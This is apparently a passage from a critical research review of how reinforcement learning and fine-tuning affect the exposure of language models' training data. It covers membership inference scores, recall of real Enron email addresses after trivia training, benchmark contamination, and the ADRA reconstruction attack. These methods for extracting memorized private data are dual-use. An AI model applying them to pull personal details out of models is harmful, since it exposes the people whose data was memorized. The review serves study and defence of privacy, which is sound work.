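Their proof assumes a model that fits its training set perfectly, so a text's probability is its share of the training texts. If a text would be expected to appear in the training set twice by chance but appears ten times, the ratio is 5. DetectGPT and the neighbourhood attack both approximate this ratio, using altered copies of the text to represent human writing in general. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, as Koike and colleagues acknowledge, but the theory gives no reason to expect training data to score low.

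### Could a low score still be a useful sign?

Oh and colleagues' rule has some merit. Most training text leaves little trace in the model, so it should score much like any other human writing, while text the model made up should score higher. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, found this pattern with other membership scores. They tested five attacks on GPT-Neo 2.7B, using Wikipedia text from its training data. A simple loss score had an AUROC of 0.657 against unseen human text, but only 0.238 against text that GPT-Neo had written itself. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the attack usually rated the model's own writing as more likely to be training data than the actual training text. Three of the other four attacks did even worse. They didn't test the neighbourhood attack, but it relies on similar signals.

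Among a model's own outputs, then, a low score might pick out text that resembles ordinary training data. But Oh and colleagues counted exact copies of at least 50 tokens, which a model rarely writes unprompted unless it has memorized the passage well. Such a passage should be a sharp peak, because changing a word usually breaks the memorized sequence. The rule could therefore favor text in the style of the training data over exact copies of it.

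Boilerplate may be an exception. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that near-duplicates make the distinction between training data and other text less clear. If a legal notice exists in hundreds of slightly different versions, some altered copies may resemble other versions the model has seen. The probability would then fall less with each edit, and the notice could get a low score despite being memorized. It is unknown whether this happens often enough to matter.

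### How reliable are membership signals for pre-training data?

Even with the right sign, the score is a weak guide to pre-training data. When Mattern and colleagues tested their attack on a small GPT-2 model, its AUROC was 0.79 after fine-tuning on news, 0.77 on tweets and 0.62 on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning data is much easier to detect because there is less of it and the model saw it recently. Koike and colleagues tested the same score on the pre-training data of five Pythia models, and its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for Wikipedia, general web pages and medical papers. The score was much better at recognizing abstracts, books, news and poetry written by GPT-2 XL (0.83 to 0.95), though less so for a chat model, MPT-30B (0.58 to 0.73).

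*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, concludes that existing attacks on pre-training data do no better than random guessing under rigorous conditions. It blames the fact that a model typically sees each text only once, among a vast variety of others. This is slightly too pessimistic. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pre-trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run a much stronger attack. It compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 other models, about half of which trained on that text. In typical training conditions, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the size of the target model. That is clearly better than guessing, but nobody could afford the same attack on a large commercial model. (Yin and colleagues argue that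 scores from a fixed model may miss a signal that further training can bring out.)

Repetition makes detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Web boilerplate can appear thousands of times in a training set, so it may well be easier to detect than these averages suggest, but a high score would normally be the sign that it was in the training data.

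A reward could also identify training data without favoring text that a model can reproduce. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently labeled as one model's training data, and the label was correct for 713. They measured how likely the model was to continue each text correctly from its first 50 tokens. Even the easiest of the 713 would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The model was small and had seen its data only once, so the gap between identifying training data and reproducing it might be narrower for OPT.

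### What the reward model learned

The reward model's input is only the text, not the probabilities, so its accuracy of 63% to 69% shows that low-scoring texts differ from high-scoring ones in the text itself. This doesn't show that the low-scoring texts contained more training data, since a reward model could also have learned labels that depended on the number of commas.

The reward model's accuracy also had little connection with how much exposure rose. Accuracy was highest for OPT-350M, whose exposure rose the least (1.6-fold), and lowest for OPT-13B, whose exposure rose 4.1-fold.

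The paper doesn't report a direct check, which would have taken little work. Oh and colleagues had the scored texts and a searchable copy of most of the training data, so they could have counted how many copies fell in the preferred half. At the rate they measured before training, the six sets of 100,000 texts would contain about 870 copies. If the score had nothing to do with copying, about half of these would be in the preferred half, give or take 3 percentage points (somewhat more if many copies repeat the same passages). A share of 60% would support their rule, while 40% would suggest that they had it backwards.

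The size of the rise is also hard to attribute to the labels alone. Keeping only the preferred half of the original samples would at most double the share of copies, and only if that half contained all of them. For exposure to rise fourfold or eightfold, training must have pushed the models toward texts with unusually high rewards, or changed them in some way the labels weren't meant to produce.

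### New passages or a second draw?

Oh and colleagues' best evidence for new access is that most copies from the four larger models overlapped little with the reference model's. But a second sample from the reference model would also contain many passages that the first did not.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many copies in a second draw would come from new passages. The Good–Turing method, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see, takes the share of observations that occurred exactly once as the chance that the next one will be new. OPT-6.7B's 145 original copies came from 130 passages, so between 115 and 129 passages must have appeared exactly once. Dividing these by 145 gives an estimate of about 79% to 89%.

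The 64-token threshold for overlap raises the figure further, because copies shorter than 64 tokens cannot meet it. The last column adjusts for this by assuming that repeated copies have the same mix of lengths as the rest.

| Model | Reported share with little overlap | New passages expected in a second reference draw | Share with little overlap expected in that draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 70.3% | 53% to 75% | 81% to 90% |
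| OPT-2.7B | 97.7% | 51% to 75% | 72% to 85% |
| OPT-6.7B | 98.0% | 79% to 89% | 92% to 96% |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 71% to 85% | 84% to 92% |

Only OPT-2.7B is well above what an unchanged model would probably produce. OPT-1.3B is below it, perhaps because the trained model kept repeating one long passage. These estimates are crude, and a real second draw of 100,000 texts would be far better. Still, the estimates show that a high share of "unique" copies is weak evidence that training exposed anything new.

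### Three explanations for the rise

If the reward contained a membership signal, training would have favored outputs with copied text, and exposure would have risen as intended. The reward may have contained such a signal if low scores identify boilerplate with many variants, but most of the evidence on membership scores suggests it did not.

A second explanation is that the reward favored a style, so the models wrote more of the kinds of text that carry standard notices. This would explain both the rise in copies from Wikipedia and the greater variety of the outputs. A reward for low perturbation discrepancy pushes a model away from its own probability peaks, whereas sharpening pushes it toward them, so the reward should make the text more varied.

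The third possibility is general drift, meaning that almost any PPO training would have increased copying. Without control runs, the experiment can't rule this out.

The shift in style seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has published an experiment that compares the three. The predictions below for three versions of the experiment, each with different labels or pairs, are inferences from those explanations.

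| Change to the experiment | If the score marks membership | If the reward favors a style | If training causes general drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | A similar rise |
| Reversed labels | Exposure falls | Exposure falls, with a larger share of copies from chats | A similar rise |
| Original labels, but each pair matched for style and subject | Exposure still rises | Little or no rise | A similar rise |

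Random labels would distinguish drift from the other two explanations. Matched pairs would distinguish membership from style, because the reward model would compare one patent with another or one chat with another and couldn't be accurate by recognizing the type of document.

The result for reversed labels also matters in practice, because the defense that Oh and colleagues propose would increase exposure if general drift caused the rise.

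## Can reinforcement learning on harmless tasks expose unrelated memorized data?

Oh and colleagues set out to expose training data. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested whether fine-tuning for a more common purpose, such as getting more facts right, can also expose private details. They trained three chat models on trivia questions, and all three then produced more real email addresses than before. The increase is probably real, at least in the two larger models, but the evidence comes from one collection of emails and one training run per model.

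### From trivia to email addresses

The training used GRPO on 1,052 short factual questions, mostly about obscure subjects, with answers from Wikipedia. A response that contained the right answer earned the full reward, any other non-empty response earned a tenth of it, and an empty response earned nothing.

The training set contained no email addresses. Zhang and Mireshghallah also describe it as free of personal information, but that overstates it, because one of their examples asks for a named person's date of birth. The answers are public, so including such questions is hardly a privacy problem, but it makes the result less surprising. Questions that give a name and ask for a detail are fairly similar to a test that gives a name and asks for an email address. Training on arithmetic would better test whether harmless training in general has this effect.

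The test covered 200 people from the Enron corpus whose addresses did not fit the six common patterns. Zhang and Mireshghallah asked for each address in five wordings and sampled ten answers to each. They seem to count a person as recalled if any wording worked, which would give the model up to 50 attempts per person. The table gives their recall figures as numbers of people. The intervals come from the earlier formula for a ratio of two counts.

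| Model | Recalled before | Recalled after | Factor | 95% interval | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 (0.005) | 10 (0.050) | 10 | 1.3 to 77 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 (0.050) | 27 (0.135) | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.4 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 (0.155) | 74 (0.370) | 2.4 | 1.6 to 3.5 | 43 |

The factor of increase and the absolute increase rank the models in opposite orders. Qwen3-8B has by far the largest factor, but only because it started with a single success. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the smallest factor, but the number of people it exposed rose by 43, nearly five times the rise for Qwen3-8B. The number of additional people exposed is more useful to anyone whose address is in the corpus.

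Both tests used the same 200 names, but the intervals treat the tests as independent because the published totals don't allow a paired comparison. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance even under the least favorable assumption. In that case, Qwen3-8B would have lost the one address it had produced and gained ten others. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided in favor of gains would happen about once in 170 times. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst case is 74 gains and 31 losses, which is even less likely to happen by chance.

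Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked each model to list any Enron addresses it knew. The number of genuine addresses rose from 0 to 16 for Qwen3-8B, from 5 to 65 for Qwen3.5-397B and from 50 to 83 for DeepSeek-V3.1. This doesn't fit well with their claim that the effect scales with model size. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the largest of the three, with 671 billion parameters, but it gained 33 addresses while Qwen3.5-397B gained 60. The models also differ in design and training data, as Zhang and Mireshghallah acknowledge, so comparing three of them can't show much about the effect of size.

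### Better recall or more guesses?

None of the 100 decoy addresses ever appeared, but a decoy counts as recalled only if the model produces the exact address that the experimenters made up. A model could invent a different address for each of the 100 fictional people and still score zero. The result therefore doesn't support Zhang and Mireshghallah's conclusion that the model did not become more willing to invent plausible addresses. Testing that would require counting how often the model offered any address for a fictional person.

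Training may have made the model guess more, because a wrong answer earned the same reward as "I don't know" and a right answer earned ten times as much. If some real addresses are easier to guess than the decoys, a model that guesses more would recall more of those addresses.

The precision figures are more reassuring, because wild guessing would have lowered them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, 82.0% of the addresses in the open lists were genuine before training and 82.2% were afterwards. Together with the counts, these percentages imply that the lists grew from 61 addresses to 101, and the false addresses from 11 to 18. However, a model that had only learned to write longer lists could produce the same figures. Having the original model continue until it had listed 101 addresses would show whether its precision fell.

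The open request is also more vulnerable than the targeted test to guessed addresses. The prompt supplies no names but tells the model to write one beside each address, so a model that remembers an employee's name can build the address from the usual company pattern. The filter for predictable addresses covered only the 200 targets, so the open lists could contain many guessed addresses.

The drop in refusals explains little of the rise. Refusal rates fell from 86.3% to 81.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 12.9% to 7.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, and stayed at 8.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Qwen3-8B therefore answered about 1.4 times as often as before, and Qwen3.5-397B about 1.06 times as often. If the extra answers were no better than the others, they would account for at most those factors, far below the full increases of 10 and 2.7 times. However, the refusal count relies on set phrases, so it would miss a model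 that used to reply vaguely and now names an address.

Zhang and Mireshghallah also report that reasoning ability held steady, based on 60 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Qwen3-8B scored between 78% and 89% on these questions throughout training, but a test this short could miss a drop of several points. The questions covered geography, world history and biology, so they mostly tested knowledge, which the training was meant to improve, rather than reasoning.

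### How much weight can the result bear?

The reported figures come from the checkpoint with the highest recall, which inflates them. The training schedule allowed for about 65 tests per run. If training had changed nothing and each test were an independent draw, a model that averages 1 person per test would reach about 4 in its best test, one that averages 10 would reach about 18, and one that averages 31 would reach about 43. The reported results were 10, 27 and 74, so choosing the best checkpoint doesn't fully explain them.

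Selection comes closest to explaining the result for Qwen3-8B, because one success is a poor estimate of the model's starting recall. If its true average was 4, it would still recall one person or none about 9% of the time, and the best of 65 tests would be 9 or 10. But its recall climbed as its reward on the trivia questions rose, which selection would not produce. I am fairly confident about the two larger models and less confident about this one.

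The runs had no KL penalty. Adding one might reduce the exposure, but it might also make little difference, because the penalty measures how far the model has changed on the questions it trains on. It would directly limit changes in the model's answers to trivia, but would affect its answers about email addresses only as a side effect.

The choice of corpus probably matters more. Enron's emails have been public for years, and an address can recur in the headers of many messages. A private detail that appears once on an obscure web page is probably memorized less firmly, and the experiment doesn't show that trivia training would expose it.

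The biggest omission is a comparison with other kinds of training. Without a model trained on the same questions by supervised fine-tuning, or one trained with random rewards, it is unclear whether the rise depends on reinforcement learning. In the earlier PopQA experiment, supervised fine-tuning barely helped with held-out facts, which suggests that reinforcement learning does matter. But supervised training can bring out long passages from books, so it may or may not bring out email addresses too.

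It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain. Someone who can fine-tune DeepSeek-V3.1 can also ask the original model the same question a thousand times. If the original then recalled as many addresses, the training would have saved the attacker effort without exposing anything they couldn't already extract.

### Test answers as memorized data

Researchers can also study this question with mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks' questions and solutions are widely available on the web, so models often train on them by accident, a problem called contamination. If reinforcement learning makes a contaminated model recall the answers, its score will rise even if it is no better at mathematics.

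The random-reward experiment described earlier comes from *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a series of increasingly poor rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before the training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
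| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with half of all responses rewarded | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The gains mostly disappeared on newer questions. On AIME 2024, a math competition exam, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised the score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

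*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for contamination directly by cutting off each question partway through, since mathematical skill alone wouldn't let a model reproduce the missing text. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B saw only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question word for word, including the number 2²⁴, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

The test also checks whether the model's continuation contains the right answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% of the answers right, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's score is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with the full questions, although they used a different prompt format.

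The test is more convincing when less of the question is shown. With 80% visible, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions exactly, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of those in LiveMathBench, the newer benchmark, so some endings are evidently easy to guess. With only 40% visible, Llama completed 0.6% of MATH-500 questions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2%, a gap that is very hard to explain without memorization.

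Showing that a model has memorized a test is easier than showing that memorization caused its gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* bases the causal claim on newly generated arithmetic problems, on which random rewards gave no reliable improvement. But those problems also differ from MATH-500 in that they are long chains of operations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, and the reward gave partial credit for near misses. Random rewards might have failed there because the model had no better method for training to bring out, and not only because it had no memorized answers.

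### Looking inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines what changed inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One of its measures is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of one half. As the model trained on wrong answers, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. Both rose in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

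Answer perplexity would also fall if the model had become better at solving problems, so the fall doesn't prove recall. Perplexity on the full text rose, which makes better problem solving a less plausible explanation, but the rise could also be ordinary damage from training on a bad reward.

The researchers then looked for the layers responsible. The model processes text through 28 layers in sequence. They copied internal activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then gave the trained model's correct answers. Recovery of these answers was high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

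To test this, they put the original weights back into parts of the trained model. These are the results on questions that had gone from wrong to right:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with original weights in layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with original weights in layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered scores more, but it also replaced three layers instead of two. The loss per layer was 4 points against 3 on MATH-500 and 5.3 against 5 on MinervaMath, so the special role of layers 18 to 20 looks much less clear than the totals suggest. Restoring three layers elsewhere in the network would be a useful comparison. A model with trained weights only in the middle layers, 18 to 22, scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the original, so those layers were not enough by themselves.

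The 78% in the first row is odd. The original model was supposed to have gotten these questions wrong, so its score should be close to zero. Perhaps the second test used a different prompt or new random samples. Either way, the original model could already answer most of these questions under some conditions, so training seems to have made many of the answers more reliable without uncovering any that the model couldn't give before.

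The most persuasive evidence comes from a detector that reads layer 19 and weakens selected neurons when it finds signs of a memorized answer. It responded to 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector never responded to the 30 questions in AIME 2025 or the 100 in LiveMathBench. It might be recognizing the style of an older benchmark, but the lost answers suggest that some of the gain depended on the weakened neurons. These 19 answers are 15% of the 128, so the experiment leaves most of the gain unexplained.

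Llama and OLMo showed no comparable pattern in their layers. This fits the contamination explanation, but bad rewards barely improved these models, so there was little gain to trace. Qwen3-8B is more informative because it showed signs of contamination and improved under bad rewards. Copying its activations layer by layer still did not reproduce the pattern, so the mechanism may be specific to the Qwen2.5-Math models.

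### Skill and format as rival explanations

Shao and colleagues favor a different explanation, that training makes the model use a helpful habit more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90%, even when the rewards were random. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

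This is good evidence that the habit matters, but it doesn't rule out memorization. The code may have come from worked solutions in the training data, and writing in that style could cue the model to recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found code in some of the model's answers to incomplete questions. However, Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which simple recall of an answer can't explain.

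Contamination also can't explain gains on problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints with random rewards. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 13.7 percentage points when trained on its own responses. The earlier one, from the end of general pre-training, gained 2.9 points when trained on the same responses. Only the later checkpoint had begun training on a more specialized mixture of data, so the random rewards may have brought out skills learned at that stage. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, though mainly on MATH-500.

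Some apparent gains from reinforcement learning are only changes in answer format. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored outputs that four 7-billion-parameter models produced before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Common scoring programs look for an answer inside a box, but before this training, the models often stated it in a sentence. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 percentage points with these programs and 4.0 with a program that accepted both forms, so the change in format accounted for 82% of the reported gain.

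Lyu's result doesn't clearly extend to MATH-500, where both versions of the models boxed nearly all the answers that the program could read, and the format gain was close to zero. A larger model with a different training recipe also showed almost no format gain. Still, Shao and colleagues gained 13.8 points on MATH-500 by rewarding the box alone, so teaching a model to finish its answer properly can evidently help. Even *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes the small gain on LiveMathBench to format and existing skill.

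These explanations are compatible, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably gained from all of them. The partial-question test is more useful than the accuracy score for measuring exposure, because the model has to produce text that it could hardly have worked out. Running the test on all 500 questions before and after training would give a proper amplification factor.

### Planting the answers

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, avoided much of this uncertainty by deliberately contaminating models. They continued pre-training two copies each of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one copy of each model, the training data also included the test questions and answers from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MBPP (programming), which appeared five times early in the run. By the end, the contaminated copies had almost no advantage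 over the clean ones.

They then trained both copies on clean practice problems, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, and the advantage came back. It exceeded 2 percentage points in nearly every comparison and reached 4 in the smallest model. General improvement can't explain the gap, because the clean copy got the same further training. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced a larger gap than GRPO, so the effect isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

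After GRPO, the contaminated copies also did better on related tests they had not seen, while supervised fine-tuning helped only on the leaked tests. Kocyigit and Yildirim think this suggests that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into general skill. The evidence is weaker for mathematics, where the related test consists of edited GSM8K questions. The planted examples also used the test's exact prompt format, so the contaminated copies may have learned the format as well as the answers. Each condition seems to rest on a single training run, and the reported intervals leave out variation between runs.

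Reinforcement learning can also make contamination harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers contaminated models through supervised fine-tuning and then applied GRPO. The AUROC of every detection method fell on every benchmark. A developer who relied on such a detector could conclude that a model was cleaner after reinforcement learning, even if it still had the answers memorized.

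The planted-answer experiment is the best evidence that clean training can revive memorized material, but its practice problems closely resembled the leaked ones. The trivia questions also had something in common with the email test. It is still unknown whether training on a truly unrelated task, such as arithmetic, would expose anyone's address.

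## What changes when the reward is for reconstructing a given text?

In the experiments described so far, the reward did not include the text whose exposure was measured. Yin and colleagues include it in their Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA), which tests whether a text someone already has was in the model's training data. The model gets the opening, writes possible endings, and earns more reward the more they resemble the real one. Rewarding the model this way made training texts easier to tell from other texts in all of the paper's main tests. The evidence that the model recalls those texts better is weaker, because the reward can also teach it the endings.

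### How the attack works

The tester starts with a pool of candidate texts and splits each into an opening and an ending. For books, Wikipedia articles and research papers, the opening is about half of the text. GRPO training covers the whole pool at once, both members and non-members, and runs for 30 to 200 steps. The model writes 32 endings each time it gets an opening. The tester then samples new endings for each candidate and scores it by how closely they match the true ending.

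Three scores measure resemblance:

- Token set similarity is the share of the true ending's distinct tokens that appear anywhere in the sample.
- The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, as a share of the true ending's length.
- N-gram coverage is the share of the true ending's runs of three or more tokens that also appear in the sample.

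Suppose the true ending is "the cat sat on the mat", the model writes "the cat lay on the mat", and each word is one token. The three scores are 0.80, 0.83 and 0.11, so a sample can score well on the first two without reproducing much of the wording. The reward is either n-gram coverage alone or the average of all three, with a penalty for endings that are much too long or too short.

Yin and colleagues worried that rewarding only the true ending would teach the model that ending too strongly and hide any trace of earlier training. So they compared each sample with eight endings, the true one and seven distractors from other candidates, and used the highest similarity to any of them as the reward. The model can earn reward by moving toward any of the eight, and they expected it to move toward the true ending more readily if it had seen that ending before.

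The adaptive version, ADRA+, adds a prior guess, p, that the text is a member. The guess comes from the probabilities that the original model gives the text:

reward = p × best match among all eight endings + (1 − p) × best match among the seven distractors

If the true ending is the best match, an extra 0.1 of similarity to it adds 0.09 to the reward when p is 0.9, but only 0.01 when p is 0.1.

### Better detection

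The baseline comes from Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, who sampled endings from an unmodified model and measured their overlap with the true one. These are the AUROC scores:

| Candidate texts | Unmodified model | ADRA | ADRA+ | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA (books) | 0.736 | 0.762 | 0.784 | Newer books |
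| Harder Wikipedia set | 0.543 | 0.591 | 0.606 | Newer versions of the same articles |
| Dolma3 arXiv (research papers) | 0.815 | 0.918 | 0.924 | Newer papers |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.727 | 0.856 | 0.859 | Newer problems |
| Olympia Math | 0.595 | 0.671 | 0.705 | A random share of the problems |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 0.904 | 0.984 | – | Another model's solutions to the same problems |
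| Gemini distillation | 0.808 | 0.852 | – | Another model's solutions to the same problems |

Only the first three rows concern pre-training data. For AIME and Olympia Math, Yin and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the member problems and their solutions. For the distillation tests, they fine-tuned a model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The paper's text and tables disagree in several places. The text gives 97.0% and 86.9% for the two distillation tests, but the table has 98.4 and 85.2. The table is probably right, because its figures match the improvements over sampling quoted in the same passage of the text (8.0 and 4.4 points). The text also describes ADRA+ as the best method on every paraphrased pre-training set, but plain ADRA did better on Wikipedia (0.584 against 0.566).

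A method that takes much less compute nearly matched ADRA+ on Olympia Math, with an AUROC of 0.703. It compares the fine-tuned model's loss on each text with that of Llama 2, the model it was built from. The method did worse on AIME (0.678), and it needs a related model that has not trained on the texts.

### More of the right words

Yin and colleagues also report how closely the samples matched the true endings of member texts. The table shows averages before and after training, using ADRA for the distillation test and ADRA+ for the rest. Shared vocabulary is the number of distinct tokens found in both texts, as a percentage of those found in either.

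| Candidate texts | Shared vocabulary (%) | Length of longest common subsequence | N-gram coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | 15.6 → 18.5 | 46 → 54 | 1.5 → 2.4 |
| Harder Wikipedia set | 11.4 → 14.1 | 42 → 33 | 7.6 → 6.0 |
| Dolma3 arXiv | 11.9 → 12.6 | 35 → 60 | 2.4 → 5.0 |
| AIME | 12.9 → 18.1 | 27 → 39 | 5.7 → 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 25.5 → 44.5 | 82 → 143 | 22.3 → 47.7 |

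On Wikipedia, the model reproduced more of the target text's words but fewer of its phrases. N-gram coverage, the closest of these measures to actual copying, fell by a fifth with ADRA+ and by more than two fifths with plain ADRA, yet detection still improved.

The best of the 32 samples improved much less than the average. On AIME, average n-gram coverage doubled, but the best sample's coverage rose only from 14.7% to 17.2%. Training mostly made ordinary samples more like the best ones the original model could already write. Part of that change may come from the sampling temperature, which was 1.0 for the original model and 0.7 for the trained one. Sampling the original model at 0.7 would have shown how much.

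The published examples also fall short of recitation. One reconstruction of a paper on hearing tests shares terms such as "Gaussian process" and "stopping criterion" with the original, but few sentences. A reconstruction of a DeepSeek-R1 solution matches it nearly word for word but ends with 2010 instead of 4018.

### Taught or recalled?

The reward depends on the true ending, so a model could improve without remembering anything. With the published settings for Dolma3, the model makes about 480 scored attempts at each text during training. That could be enough to learn which technical terms or characters' names earn more reward.

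The comparison with non-members is the main safeguard against mistaking teaching for recall. Plain ADRA treats members and non-members exactly alike, so if training taught the model every ending equally well, both groups would improve together and AUROC would not be expected to rise. The rise suggests that the two groups differ in some way that training brings out. But Yin and colleagues give reconstruction scores only for members, so nobody can calculate how much of the improvement was recall. If n-gram coverage on Dolma3 went from 2.0% to 4.0% for non-members and from 2.4% to 5.0% for members, the growth factor for members would be only 1.04 times that for non-members, and nearly all of the apparent doubling would be teaching.

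Most of the distractors are endings of unrelated texts, so they help less than one might expect. A sample that sensibly continues its opening should usually match the true ending best, and the reward then works as if the distractors weren't there. The paper doesn't report how often a distractor matches the sample better than the true ending does. The Wikipedia test is better designed, because one of its distractors is the other version of the same article.

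In the distillation tests, the model gets a problem and earns reward for resembling either DeepSeek's solution or Gemini's, whichever is closer, so the reward doesn't indicate which one it trained on. The score of 0.984 must therefore reflect something already in the model. That could be DeepSeek's general style, which the model would also have picked up from solutions to other problems, rather than memory of these specific solutions. Leaving some of DeepSeek's solutions out of the distillation and using them as non-members would distinguish the two explanations.

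ADRA+ is weaker evidence of recall than plain ADRA, because its reward trains the model more strongly toward the true ending when the text already looks like training data. This is fair for a detector, but some of the final difference between members and non-members then reflects that initial guess about membership. The guess alone had an AUROC of 0.783 on AIME. Plain ADRA, which doesn't use the guess, did almost as well as ADRA+ there.

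Yin and colleagues trained and tested on the same candidates. The most useful missing experiment would reward reconstruction on one set of texts and measure it on another. If reconstruction then improved more for members in the second set than for non-members, training would have made memorized text easier to reconstruct in general.

### The comparison with supervised training

On AIME, Yin and colleagues found that AUROC rose as reinforcement learning continued but fell under supervised fine-tuning. This is probably because supervised training makes the exact wording of every ending more probable, so the model soon finds non-members as probable as members. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes, so it is less able to teach it a new ending. Both contrastive versions of the reward did better than a reward for the true ending alone.

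This comparison used one random seed, with 16 members and 16 non-members. With so few texts, an AUROC near 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.96. The two methods used the same texts, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score, but the comparison still needs repeating. In a related test on AIME, the word-overlap rewards gave an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.788 when another language model judged the resemblance, 0.769 for a reward based on similarity of meaning, and 0.748 with no training. A sample this small could easily produce those gaps by chance.

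Supervised training can improve detection if it uses different texts. In *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on a small set of unseen texts. Other unseen texts of the same kind became much more predictable to the model, while texts from its training data hardly changed. Scoring each text by how much its predictability changed raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.92 on an older Wikipedia set. The whole improvement came from the change in the unseen texts, so a membership test can get much better without exposing more training data.

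### Differences in date

The fine-tuning test shows how much a difference in date between members and non-members can inflate AUROC. When its developers deleted the dates from the Wikipedia texts, AUROC after fine-tuning fell from 0.92 to 0.76, and when they changed every year to 2023, it fell to 0.71. (Editing the texts also disturbs the model's probabilities, so dates may not account for the whole drop.)

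ADRA's best result on pre-training data, 0.924 on Dolma3, has the same weakness. The member papers date from April 2023 or earlier, and the non-members appeared at least about two years later. Paraphrasing both groups lowered the ADRA+ score only slightly, to 0.903, while the score from sampling the unmodified model dropped from 0.815 to 0.704. The ADRA+ score evidently depended more on content than on exact wording, and the content of papers changes with their date.

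Dates can't explain all of the improvement, because AUROC also rose on Olympia Math, which has a random split, by 7.6 points with ADRA and 11.0 with ADRA+. But the model had trained on those members shortly before the attack, so they are a poor guide to pre-training data. The best test for that is the harder Wikipedia set, which Hallinan and colleagues built from pairs of old and new versions of the same article, similar in length but different enough in wording to tell apart. AUROC rose there by a modest 4.8 points with ADRA and 6.3 with ADRA+.

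### Members lost less than non-members

In a follow-up, *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at what the training does inside the model. They applied ADRA and ADRA+ to AIME, Olympia Math and the harder Wikipedia set. They gave each model the true text and measured, at every layer, how well a simple classifier could predict the next token from the model's internal activations and how well the model's own output stage could.

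The first measure changed little, and by about the same amount for members and non-members. The second got worse. The log-probability of the true next token fell by as much as 0.83 in the later layers, though it fell less for members. With ADRA+, the gap between members and non-members at the final layer was 0.18 on AIME and 0.20 on Olympia Math. On these two sets, members seem to have stood out mainly because training damaged the model's predictions on them less. The effect was weaker on Wikipedia. Dai and colleagues suggest that traces of pre-training are harder to amplify, and note that the prior guess in ADRA+ was no better than chance on that set.

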